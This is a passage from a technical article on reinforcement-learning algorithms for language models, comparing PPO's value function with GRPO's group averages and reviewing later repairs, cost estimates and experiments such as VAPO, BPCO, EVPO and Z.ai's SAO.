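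Interconnects argued in 2024 that labs chose their algorithms mostly for simplicity, because the teams were fairly new and were building modular systems. It also said that DPO is easier to scale but online reinforcement learning has a higher performance ceiling. If so, a lab could sensibly choose DPO despite its lower ceiling, because it could run it sooner and with more people contributing.

Labs have reason to restore the value function when waiting for slow rollouts is a bigger problem than memory use. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a value function roughly doubles the memory needed for training. But GRPO can't compute a group average until every response in the group is finished. Suppose seven of eight rollouts on a coding task take ten minutes and the last takes an hour. The seven finished rollouts sit unused for 50 minutes. In asynchronous training, the policy keeps updating on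 rollouts from other prompts, so the seven also go out of date. With a value function, each rollout can go into training as soon as it ends. Z.ai adopted this method, with one rollout per prompt, to train GLM-5.2 on agent tasks.

A rough calculation shows how a part can pay for itself in one setting and not in another. Wei and colleagues estimate that generating rollouts took about 80 percent of the processor time in their GRPO runs on long agent tasks. Assume that a value function costs as much to update as the policy and lets a lab use a fifth fewer rollouts:

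| | Generating rollouts | Updating the policy | Updating the value function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long task, group averages | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Long task, value function | 64 | 16 | 16 | 96 |
| Short task, group averages | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Short task, value function | 32 | 48 | 48 | 128 |

If costs explain the pattern, labs should restore components soon after costs change, and different labs should do so at different times. If two labs would benefit equally from a value function, only the one with expensive rollouts should restore it. Labs with plenty of compute should have had less reason to remove components.

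### No real cycle

The remaining explanation is that the pattern mostly reflects which cases get attention. Most simplifications lasted, and the few that did not are noticed because a component's return makes an interesting paper, while its continued absence does not. Support for this explanation comes more from training recipes than from any one advocate. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models released in November, still uses a variant of GRPO. It applies group averages to complete multi-turn agent tasks, in some runs with fully asynchronous training, which Hou and colleagues consider a poor fit for groups. *Part I* (2025), subtitled *Tricks or Traps?*, found that training without a value function worked well with just two techniques and a plain PPO loss.

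Human-written example responses and pretraining text in the training objective have not come back into wide use either. The supervised stage may not count as a return, because DeepSeek released R1-Zero, an experimental model trained without it, together with R1, which was trained with it. Lambert says supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both "impossible to get around right now".

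What does return is often a new design. The value function of early RLHF was a copy of a language model that output one number per token. Its proposed successors look quite different:

- Liu and colleagues use several small value functions, each trained on different prompts.
- Shan, Zhong and colleagues, in *Bringing Value Models Back*, use a generative one, because they think that predicting the value in a single step is too hard.
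- Qi and colleagues can show theirs the reference answer, which the policy never sees.
- Venkatraman and colleagues blend theirs with the group average and give it more weight when its predictions are accurate.

On this reading, the original simplicity claim was correct about the component researchers removed. Hou and colleagues offer some support, because an earlier recipe with a value function collapsed in their experiments, as standard GRPO did. Recipes have also gained new stages, such as merging specialist models. According to Interconnects, recipes changed more in the past year than in the previous three.

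### Where the explanations agree and conflict

| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed conditions | A part helps more on long tasks and less with large batches, so it returns first where tasks are long and rollouts few | Its benefit bears no stable relation to task or budget |
| Relocated function | Removing the substitute brings back the problem that the original part solved | Training works equally well without either |
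| Weak evidence | With equal tuning, the full method catches up or wins, even on short tasks | The simple method keeps its lead under equal tuning |
| Cost and incentives | Labs drop and restore parts after the prices of memory, rollouts or engineering time change | Parts return where costs stayed the same, or stay out where costs changed sharply |
| No real cycle | Most removals last, and the parts that return have new designs | Labs reverse a large share of removals and restore the original designs |

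The changed-conditions and relocated-function explanations are compatible. A group average can replace a value function as long as sampling several responses per prompt is practical, so the conditions determine how long the substitute is good enough.

The changed-conditions and cost explanations also predict many of the same reintroductions, because long tasks make gradients noisier and rollouts more expensive. A fall in the price of memory would distinguish the two explanations. If cost is the main obstacle, labs should then bring value functions back even for short tasks, whereas the changed-conditions explanation predicts that labs will still omit them wherever large batches already give group averages an equally good gradient.

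The weak-evidence and changed-conditions explanations conflict over short tasks. Qi and colleagues found that a well-designed value function matched or beat group averages on mathematics, whereas *Li²SAO* found group averages ahead on single-turn reasoning. But the value function in *Li²SAO* was not trained before reinforcement learning began, and its slow start may explain the result. Wei and colleagues trained theirs beforehand and showed it reference solutions, yet GRPO caught up on mathematics at large batches. Neglect of the value function is a less likely reason for that result, though they rescaled advantages within each batch, which Qi and colleagues consider harmful.

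The "relocated function" and "no real cycle" explanations disagree mainly about what counts as the same component. If a component is defined by its job, the value function was never entirely removed, because a group average does part of that job. If it is defined by its design, a generative value function is a new component, and the old one never returned. Using one definition for removals and the other for returns can produce almost any answer.

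### The cruxes

Five questions would do most to decide between these explanations.

1. Does a part's benefit vary predictably with task and budget? Wei and colleagues come closest to a formula for the value function, but they measured gradients directly only in small control tasks. A stronger test would predict the break-even batch size for a new task before training starts.
2. Can researchers locate the part's job after its removal? Finding a mathematical resemblance is only a start. They also need to disable the supposed substitute, for instance by sampling one response per prompt with no baseline, and check whether the old problem returns.
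3. Does the gap survive fair tuning? Both methods need the same tuning budget, the same rule for updating the policy and tests at more than one model size. Otherwise a small difference could come from any of these.
4. Do returns follow costs? Z.ai adopted a value function for long agent tasks, while the developers of K2-Horizon kept group averages for theirs. Either the two faced different costs, or cost alone doesn't determine the choice.
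5. How many removals did labs never reverse? Answering this takes a list of removals drawn from complete recipes, since papers that announce a comeback would bias the sample. It also takes a rule, fixed in advance, for whether a redesigned part counts as a return.

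## Replacing the value function with group averages

In February 2024, two papers proposed training language models without a value function, using the rewards of several responses to the same prompt instead. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for removing the value function. It is a second model about as large as the policy, so it adds memory and compute, and it is hard to train to make accurate predictions for every token from a single final reward.

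*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models don't need predictions for partial responses. Researchers developed PPO on policies that start from random weights, where gradients are so noisy that it's worth accepting some bias to reduce the noise. After supervised fine-tuning, a language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore expected less noise and thought that reducing it didn't justify the bias from bootstrapping. Since only the finished response earns a reward, they treated the whole response as a single action.

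They first varied λ, which controls how heavily PPO bootstraps. Reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 (no bootstrapping) to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They then compared four methods on models with about 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to judge the responses against reference responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Baseline | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
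|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Value function, with bootstrapping | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient | Value function, no bootstrapping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Moving average of past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) | Average of three other responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The two middle rows are the best test of the value function as a baseline, because neither method bootstraps. A moving average, which takes almost no compute, did at least as well as a trained network. RLOO did even better, though it sampled four responses per prompt.

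These responses were short. RLOO's averaged 61 tokens in the Llama dialogue test, and the prompt and response together had to fit in 512 tokens. PPO's averaged only 16.5 tokens, which suggests a fault in those runs beyond ordinary bias. Researchers at ByteDance later traced a similar drop in response length to how they had initialized the value function.

### Deriving the two advantages

Both RLOO and GRPO sample a group of G responses to one prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G. A baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only if it doesn't depend on the response being evaluated. RLOO meets this condition by leaving that response out:

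bᵢ = average of the other G − 1 rewards

Aᵢ = rᵢ − bᵢ

GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, m, and divides by the group's standard deviation, s:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Because m includes the response's own reward, GRPO seems to violate the condition. But m equals (rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ) / G, and substituting this gives:

rᵢ − m = ((G − 1) / G) × (rᵢ − bᵢ)

Before the division by s, GRPO's advantage is therefore the leave-one-out advantage times a constant. A slightly higher learning rate cancels the difference. If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the group average is 0.25 and the advantages are:

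| Method | Correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without normalization | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | −1/3 |
| GRPO with normalization | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The first row is 3/4 of the second in both columns. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, which brings the ratio to 63/64.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because s differs between prompts. If one of 64 responses is correct, its advantage is 0.98 before the division and 7.9 after it. If half are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 0.5 before and 1 after. The division thus increases the weight of a rare success from about twice that of a common one to about eight times. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), a variant from 2025, omits the division to avoid favoring prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Lambert points out that omitting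 it has a drawback, because a prompt with one correct answer in 64 may be the kind the model most needs to learn from.

GRPO also averages the objective over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty of each token in a 100-token wrong answer. Dr. GRPO removes this per-response averaging too.

### Equal rewards and equal credit

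If all four responses are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero. The prompt then contributes nothing to the gradient apart from any KL penalty, although the lab has used compute to generate the responses.

On hard prompts, all the responses in a group often receive the same reward. If the policy solves a problem 5 percent of the time, all eight responses in a group will fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66 percent. A group of 64 reduces this to about 4 percent but requires sampling eight times as many responses. At a success rate of 50 percent, fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight have equal rewards.

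The group average also gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the four-response example, every token of the correct solution gets +0.75, including those in a false start. Every token of a wrong solution gets −0.25, even if only the last line contains an error. *DeepSeekMath* says that a single reward at the end may not be enough for complex mathematics. It also describes a version of GRPO in which a stepwise reward model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. This version again lets advantages differ within a response, but it requires another trained model.

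### Averages at every step

A value function is supposed to provide this finer credit. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VinePPO*. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and estimated the true value of each by running 256 continuations. With a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the value function picked the best step only slightly more often than chance for most of training.

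This value function explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance in rewards. Explained variance is the usual measure of how well a value function is trained, but a value function can score well on it just by recognizing easy prompts. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 95 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time. A value function that always predicts 0.95 on the first half and 0.05 on the second explains 81 percent of the variance, even though it gives every step of a solution the same value.

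In VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the value network with more sampling. A language model can resume from any partial response, so VinePPO runs nine extra continuations from each step and uses their average reward as an unbiased estimate of that step's value. If three of nine continuations succeed when started just before a step and seven of nine succeed when started just after it, the step's advantage is 7/9 − 3/9, or +0.44.

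VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both mathematics datasets, even though it used the settings tuned for PPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, each iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times faster. With a smaller model, each iteration took up to five times as long, but it reached PPO's best accuracy 3 times faster. Assigning credit to individual steps was therefore useful, even though PPO's value network did it poorly. However, a ten-step solution needs about 90 extra continuations, and longer solutions need more.

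Two 2026 papers found the same weakness in other models. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a value function for a frozen policy with 1.5 billion parameters and checked its predictions at about 5,000 points in mathematical solutions. On unseen problems, its average error was 0.161, barely below the 0.164 of a plain group average. Training it on the problems used for testing reduced the error only to 0.152. Some of this error comes from the reference values, each estimated from only 20 continuations, but the predictions also clustered tightly around the group average.

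Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, offer an explanation. Without bootstrapping, every token in a response has the same training target, the final reward R. The squared error over a response then splits into two parts:

average of (prediction − R)² = (average prediction − R)² + variance of the predictions

Training on a single response therefore penalizes any variation in the predictions. If the true chance of success is 0.2 in the first half of a response and 0.8 in the second, and the response succeeds, the accurate predictions have a loss of 0.34, while a flat prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The true values would still give the lowest loss averaged over all possible continuations, but a given partial response usually appears only once in training. Neighboring tokens also produce nearly identical updates, which pulls their predictions together.

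Li and colleagues applied the value loss to three widely spaced tokens per response. In a model with 4 billion parameters, this reduced the value function's prediction error by 36 percent at a point 30 percent of the way through a response, and by 11 and 21 percent at two later points. The policy also improved, so the usual practice of training the value function on every token was part of the problem.

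### Why PPO collapsed on long responses

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and standard PPO failed on tasks that require such long responses. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Responses became much shorter and accuracy fell as soon as training began.

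Yuan and colleagues traced the shrinkage to the value function's starting weights, which they had copied from a reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. Used as a value function, it therefore predicts too low a reward early in a response, and its predictions rise as the text grows. PPO treats each rise as evidence that the latest token helped. Early tokens accumulate more of these rises than late ones, so they receive inflated advantages. This bias drove the policy toward shorter responses.

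To stop responses from collapsing, they pretrained the value function before reinforcement learning began. They froze the policy, sampled responses from it and trained the value function on the observed rewards. The responses no longer collapsed, and 100 steps of pretraining worked better than 50 or 150.

The other fault was the default λ of 0.95. PPO implementations typically use λ to compute both the policy's advantages and the value function's training targets. The final reward then has almost no weight in the targets for early tokens, and errors in the value function's later predictions feed back into its training. Yuan and colleagues used λ = 1 for the value function, so it learned only from observed rewards, and kept a lower λ for the policy. They call the combined method Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO).

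The table gives AIME accuracy, in percent, for runs limited to about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | λ for value function | λ for policy | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |
| GRPO | – | – | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |

At λ = 1 for the policy, the value function is only a baseline, and it did worse than GRPO's group average. It beat GRPO only with some bootstrapping. Ahmadian and colleagues found the opposite on short responses, where any bootstrapping hurt. One possible reason is that in longer responses, more random choices separate an early token from the reward, which makes the reward a noisier signal for that token. Another possible reason is that bootstrapping helps only when the value function's predictions are good, and Ahmadian and colleagues did not report repairing theirs.

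The paper's main claim, a rise from 5.6 to 49, overstates the effect of the repairs because the higher score came from a run with twice the length limit. At that limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. VC-PPO's advantage was mostly confined to mathematics. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GRPO was slightly ahead, 49.4 to 48.8.

### VAPO and the length of the response

An overlapping ByteDance team soon extended this work. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, pointed out that no fixed λ suits both short and long responses, and made λ depend on the response's length l:

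λ = 1 − 1 / (0.05 × l)

This gives 0.8 for a response of 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. The final reward loses about 63 percent of its remaining weight with each twentieth of the response, counting back from the end, whatever the length. Under the fixed setting of 0.95, it lost that much every 20 tokens.

Even so, the final reward has almost no direct effect on the advantages of tokens in the first half of a response. Their credit comes from changes in the value function's predictions. If those predictions didn't change during a response, early tokens would get almost no credit, so VAPO's strong results suggest that its value function tracked some of the progress within it.

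On the 2024 AIME problems, VAPO scored 60.4 with the same 32-billion-parameter base model. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, had scored 50. VAPO matched that score in 60 percent of DAPO's training steps, and three repeated runs all ended between 60 and 61. The team then removed each of its seven changes to PPO in turn:

| Change removed | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Value function pretraining | 11 |
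| Separate λ for value function and policy | 33 |
| Length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token | 53 |
| Extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Several responses per prompt | 55 |

Only the first three changes concern the value function. DAPO already had the higher clipping limit, equal weight for every token and several responses per prompt, but not the extra imitation term. Without that term VAPO scored 54, so the value function may account for only about four of the ten points by which VAPO beat DAPO. VAPO also still sampled 16 responses per prompt, although a value function can in principle make repeated sampling unnecessary.

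### A step-by-step rebuild

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues investigated which details of PPO cause its instability. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly full reward on such a small, easy set, so failure would indicate a fault in the optimization. They changed one detail at a time, usually keeping the earlier changes.

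1. **The limit on policy updates.** Standard PPO collapsed even at λ = 1. The ratio limit lets a token with probability 0.5 move by 0.1 but a token with probability 0.001 by only 0.0002. Qi and colleagues limited the absolute change in probability instead, and training became stable. The value function was the same in both runs, so this first collapse did not require its removal. Lowering λ to 0.99 brought instability back, and they used that setting to test the next changes.
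2. **Bounded predictions.** The rewards were 0 or 1, but the value function could output any number and often went outside that range. Qi and colleagues passed its output through a function that always returns a value between 0 and 1. This removed the extreme errors, and reward approached its maximum.
3. **Observed rewards as targets.** As in VC-PPO, they trained the value function on final rewards only. With bootstrapped targets, it had appeared to explain nearly all the variance even while training was unstable, because the targets contained its own earlier predictions.
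4. **Unnormalized advantages.** Many PPO implementations subtract the batch average from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation. Once the policy solves nearly everything, the remaining advantages are small and mostly noise. If their standard deviation is 0.01, the division makes them a hundred times larger. Leaving the advantages alone gave similar training reward and better results on new problems.

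Length-adaptive λ also helped, but with a constant of 0.4 instead of VAPO's 0.05. At 0.4, the final reward keeps about 8 percent of its weight at the first token, so the method relies less on the value function's predictions. Giving the value function the reference answer sped up learning but also caused earlier overfitting on the small dataset.

Qi and colleagues call the result Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO) and tested it against Dr. GRPO. Both methods used the same policy update rule and the same total number of responses, but Dr. GRPO sampled 16 responses per prompt, while BPCO sampled one per prompt and used 16 times as many prompts. BPCO did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 problems. It also did better with one of two 30-billion-parameter models and about equally well with the other. On open-ended prompts graded with a written rubric, BPCO learned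 faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

They also included a value function with VC-PPO's separate λ and VAPO's length-adaptive λ but without the bounded predictions, and they still normalized the advantages. With this version, one of the larger models stopped gaining accuracy on new problems after 100 steps, so the ByteDance repairs were not always enough. The comparison with Dr. GRPO used equal numbers of responses but did not count the memory and computation the value function needed.

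### How truncated responses change the objective

A long response may reach the length limit before it gives an answer. Its low reward reflects the limit as much as the quality of the reasoning, and many GRPO users exclude such responses from training. In September 2026, *EasyPPO* identified a problem with doing the same in PPO. If the value function is also trained without truncated responses, it learns the expected reward of a response given that the response finishes. The paper proves that, if the value function is accurate and each response is treated as one action, the policy then maximizes that conditional reward and has no direct incentive to finish its responses within the limit.

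A policy that finishes 80 percent of its responses and gets half of those right succeeds 40 percent of the time. One that finishes only 10 percent and gets 90 percent of those right succeeds 9 percent of the time, yet it scores higher under the altered objective.

This also happened in a coding experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model and a 32,768-token limit, where reward among finished responses rose while the share of truncated responses approached 100 percent. Keeping every response in training led to repeated collapses in reward. Of the three options, excluding truncated responses from policy updates but keeping them in the value function's training worked best. In the example above, if truncated responses get zero reward, this option would lower the first policy's baseline from 0.5 to 0.4. Finished responses would then have an average advantage of +0.1, which rewards the policy for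 finishing.

The same algebra applies to a group average computed only over finished responses, so the fault comes from how the data are filtered, not from using a value function. Even with this correction, reward dropped sharply late in the run. *EasyPPO* therefore also gives less weight to prompts whose rewards vary widely, because they otherwise dominate the value function's updates. It samples 16 or 32 responses per prompt to measure that variation, so it depends on groups as much as GRPO does. Its best scores were higher than PPO's by a relative 15 percent on coding, 2 percent on AIME and 9 percent on a search task, with one run per method on each task.

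### Unnecessary or badly built?

Whether group averages can replace a trained value function depends on the length of the responses. On short ones, a moving average did as well as a trained value function, even when the value function had no bootstrapping bias, so the case for the simpler method holds there. On long reasoning tasks, PPO failed largely because of inherited defaults: weights copied from a reward model, a λ chosen for robots and video games, unbounded outputs and normalized advantages. In the ByteDance experiments, changing the starting weights and λ took PPO from far below GRPO to above it. Researchers who compared group averages with standard PPO on such tasks were comparing them with a broken value function.

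The labs may still have been right to remove the value function, because choosing GRPO in 2024 let them avoid the problems of repairing it. The repairs took more than a year to work out, and the teams still disagree about which ones matter. VAPO's score fell to 11 points without value-function pretraining, whereas Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from pretraining on their small dataset and used a short version in their larger tests. Training the value function on observed rewards is the only repair that VC-PPO, VAPO and BPCO all use and describe as essential to making it sound.

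The repairs also only partly answer the original objection. Their developers judged them mainly by final accuracy and explained variance, but explained variance can be high even when a value function barely distinguishes good steps from bad ones. Li and colleagues found that predictions were flat even when the training targets were observed rewards. The case for restoring the value function would be stronger if someone repeated Kazemnejad and colleagues' test on long responses and showed that the repaired version picks the better next step well above chance.

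## When a value function is worth its cost

Even a well-built value function requires memory, computation and usually pretraining. If the changed-conditions explanation is right, a value function should be worth these resources on long tasks with few rollouts per update. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, tested this prediction in November 2026 with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models.

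Earlier studies usually compared complete recipes at a single batch size, which was 512 rollouts for VAPO. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO using the same starting policy, equal batch sizes and the same objective, which uses PPO's probability ratio but excludes tokens whose ratio falls outside the range 0.5 to 5. The methods differed only in how they estimated advantages. GRPO usually compared 16 responses to each prompt, while PPO used a value function and took one response to each of many more prompts.

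They also varied how heavily PPO bootstraps. As in VAPO, λ rose with response length, and a constant set how much weight the final reward had at the first token. In a long response, that weight was about 0.005 percent with heavy bootstrapping, 14 percent with moderate and 51 percent with light.

The simplest tasks were two simulated control problems, a pendulum and a running robot called HalfCheetah, with 5, 25 or 200 actions and a single reward at the end. In the mathematics task, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote one response per problem. In the terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran commands in a Linux shell for up to 64 turns. For both language-model tasks, the team pretrained the value function and gave it reference solutions or grading tests that the policy never saw.

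The table gives the smallest batch size at which GRPO led or tied both there and at every larger size tested. A difference counted as a lead only if it exceeded twice the standard error.

| Task | Maximum length | Heavy bootstrapping | Moderate | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
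| Pendulum | 200 actions | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO still leads |
| HalfCheetah | 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |
| Mathematics | 4,096 tokens | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
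| Terminal tasks | 65,536 tokens | Not tested | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

Longer tasks moved the crossover to larger batches, as predicted. In mathematics, the value function's lead was small and short-lived. With four rollouts per update, the best PPO version averaged 43.0 percent on five benchmarks and GRPO 40.3 percent. With 1,024 rollouts, they scored 48.1 and 48.3. The gap was wider on terminal tasks, where the scores are average success rates, in percent, on two benchmarks:

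| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, moderate bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO with light bootstrapping scored 38.8 on the two benchmarks with 512 rollouts per update, while GRPO needed 2,048 to match it. But on 500 held-out tasks from the training collection, that PPO run scored only 62.3, compared with 70.8 for GRPO's large-batch run. The extra rollouts therefore produced a gain that did not show up on the two benchmarks.

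Each terminal result comes from a single training run, and its error margin reflects only repeated tests of the finished model. The evidence for the tie also comes from only one batch size, the largest tested. The mathematics and terminal experiments used different models, rewards and training setups, so length alone may not explain why GRPO needed a larger batch in the terminal experiments. The control tasks isolate length, but they used networks with only a few thousand parameters.

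### Gradient agreement and noise

Wei and colleagues explain the crossovers by the direction of the gradient. Common optimizers rescale their updates, so the gradient's length has little effect on the size of a step. They describe each method with two numbers. Its *gradient agreement*, c, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true gradient, and equals 1 when the two point the same way. Its *noise scale*, ν, is the variance per rollout divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of B rollouts:

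expected cosine with the true gradient ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Extra rollouts help a lot when B is much smaller than ν, because noise dominates, but add almost nothing when B is much larger, because the cosine is already close to c. Bootstrapping can lower ν, but it also lowers c, and no batch size can make up for that.

Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000, while heavily bootstrapped PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 560. With 200 rollouts, the expected cosine is 0.41 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. The two are equal at 2,000 rollouts, and at 20,000 PPO reaches 0.79 and GRPO 0.95. If lighter bootstrapping gives PPO c = 0.98 and ν = 1,500, the two are equal at about 10,600 rollouts instead, and GRPO's lead beyond that point never exceeds 0.02. A difference that small would be hard to detect in a training run, which is consistent with the many ties between GRPO and lightly bootstrapped PPO.

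The team checked the formula in the control tasks, where it could estimate the true gradient from about two million rollouts. It measured c and ν at the largest batch size and used them to predict the cosine at six smaller sizes. The median error was 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. GRPO's noise scale in HalfCheetah rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200.

The value function's benefit was less consistent than the theory suggests. In HalfCheetah, PPO had lower gradient agreement than GRPO in all 90 comparisons but a lower noise scale in only 66, so in the other 24 it was no better on either measure. The formula is also hard to use in advance, because a lab would have to measure c and ν for its own task, and two million rollouts of a language-model agent would cost far more than the training run.

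### What the value function cost

On terminal tasks, PPO with moderate bootstrapping and 128 rollouts per update used an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 rollouts per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach a similar score. With 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO matched both PPO versions with 18 to 29 percent less compute. Part of that saving came from skipping groups of rollouts with equal rewards, which need no policy update.

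The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours for pretraining the value function, because all the PPO runs shared one pretrained copy. A lab that trained only one model would need about 141 hours, still less than half of GRPO's 342. The estimates also exclude the computers on which the agents run their commands. Use of those computers grows with the number of rollouts, so including it would widen PPO's advantage in the small-batch comparison and shrink GRPO's percentage saving at 2,048.

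### Explained variance

A lab can use explained variance to tell during a run whether its value function is helping:

explained variance = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

Explained variance, 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R), measures how well the value function's prediction V matches the final reward R. It is 1 when the prediction is perfect and 0 when the value function does no better than a constant. Below 0, the value function adds noise, because the advantages R − V vary more than they would if every response had the same baseline.

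Suppose the policy succeeds 80 percent of the time on half the prompts and 20 percent of the time on the rest. The rewards then have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from differences between prompts and 0.16 from chance. A value function that predicted both success rates exactly would remove the 0.09, for an explained variance of 0.36. If its predictions had random errors with a variance of 0.09, it would add as much noise as it removed, and explained variance would be zero. Errors with a variance of 0.25 would bring it down to −0.64.

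Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this boundary into a training rule in *EVPO*. For each prompt, the method computes explained variance over the group of responses. It uses the value function as the baseline if the result is positive, and the group average otherwise. They prove that, without bootstrapping, this choice never gives noisier advantages than the better of the two baselines. But the proof assumes the true variances are known, and a training run has only estimates from a small group.

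On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance was low for about the first 150 steps and the policy learned slowly. Replacing the value function's predictions with the average reward during the first 50 steps sped up learning, and so did training the value function for 200 steps beforehand. On FrozenLake, a game about crossing an icy grid, adding random noise to a trained value function made the policy worse, and enough noise made training collapse.

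The table gives each method's best success rate during training, in percent.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4 | 15.6 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake | 61.1 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 25.2 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 37.3 | 37.9 | 41.6 |

PPO beat GRPO on the three multi-turn tasks and roughly tied with it on mathematics, as the changed-conditions explanation predicts. EVPO's lead over both is harder to interpret, partly because each score covers only 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. Pretraining the value function also helped on Sokoban, so part of EVPO's lead there may come from avoiding a bad start, which a lab can do by pretraining instead of switching baselines. EVPO also saves no memory, because it keeps the value function throughout training.

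A value function can start out far worse on long tasks. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Tencent used PPO to train a 122-billion-parameter agent that can take more than 300 turns in a terminal. In an early run, an untrained value function began with an explained variance of −33.6, so the advantages had almost 35 times the variance of the rewards. Explained variance stayed negative for 30 of the 58 steps they logged. For the main run, they first trained the value function on about 14,600 other tasks. Explained variance then never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

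Higher explained variance does not guarantee a better policy, however. In the team's tests with a 27-billion-parameter model, doubling the value function's learning rate raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the policy's reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues concluded that the value function could not detect progress that the reward did not measure. They had rewarded only complete solutions, and later gave credit for each automatic check that a solution passed. That change may also have inflated explained variance, because some tasks have many more checks than others, so a value function can predict part of the score from the task alone.

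Zero is also a low bar when a lab computes explained variance over many prompts at once, because the value function then only has to do as well as one constant for the whole batch, whereas GRPO's baseline adapts to each prompt. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that fits this. On single-turn mathematics, the value function's explained variance reached zero by about step 30, but the policy fell behind GRPO after about step 50.

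### Why Z.ai changed GLM-5.2's algorithm

Z.ai's *GLM-5.2* (June 17, 2026) presents a model for long tasks with a million-token context. Z.ai had trained earlier GLM models with GRPO. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the new tasks ran so long that the team split each attempt into pieces. It could not easily average the pieces, so it switched to PPO, which judges each attempt individually.

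Suppose a successful attempt is split into two pieces and a failed one into six. The average reward is 0.5 over attempts but 0.25 over pieces, because the failed attempt counts three times as much. Comparing individual pieces doesn't work either, because GRPO assumes that all members of a group start from the same prompt, and each later piece starts from a different history. A lab could give every piece the advantage of its whole attempt, but it would still be assigning equal credit throughout the attempt and waiting for the slowest member of the group, as in GRPO. A value function can instead predict the reward from wherever a piece begins.

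Z.ai's version of PPO is Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), which Hou and colleagues described in July. SemiAnalysis lists it among the techniques behind both GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3, together with compaction, which replaces older parts of a long history with a summary. SAO works as follows:

1. The policy makes one attempt at each prompt, and the attempt enters training as soon as it ends.
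2. A filter compares each token's current probability with the one recorded when the policy wrote it. In the mathematics runs, tokens with a ratio outside the range 0.7 to 6 had no effect on the update. This protects training from attempts that older versions of the policy produced.
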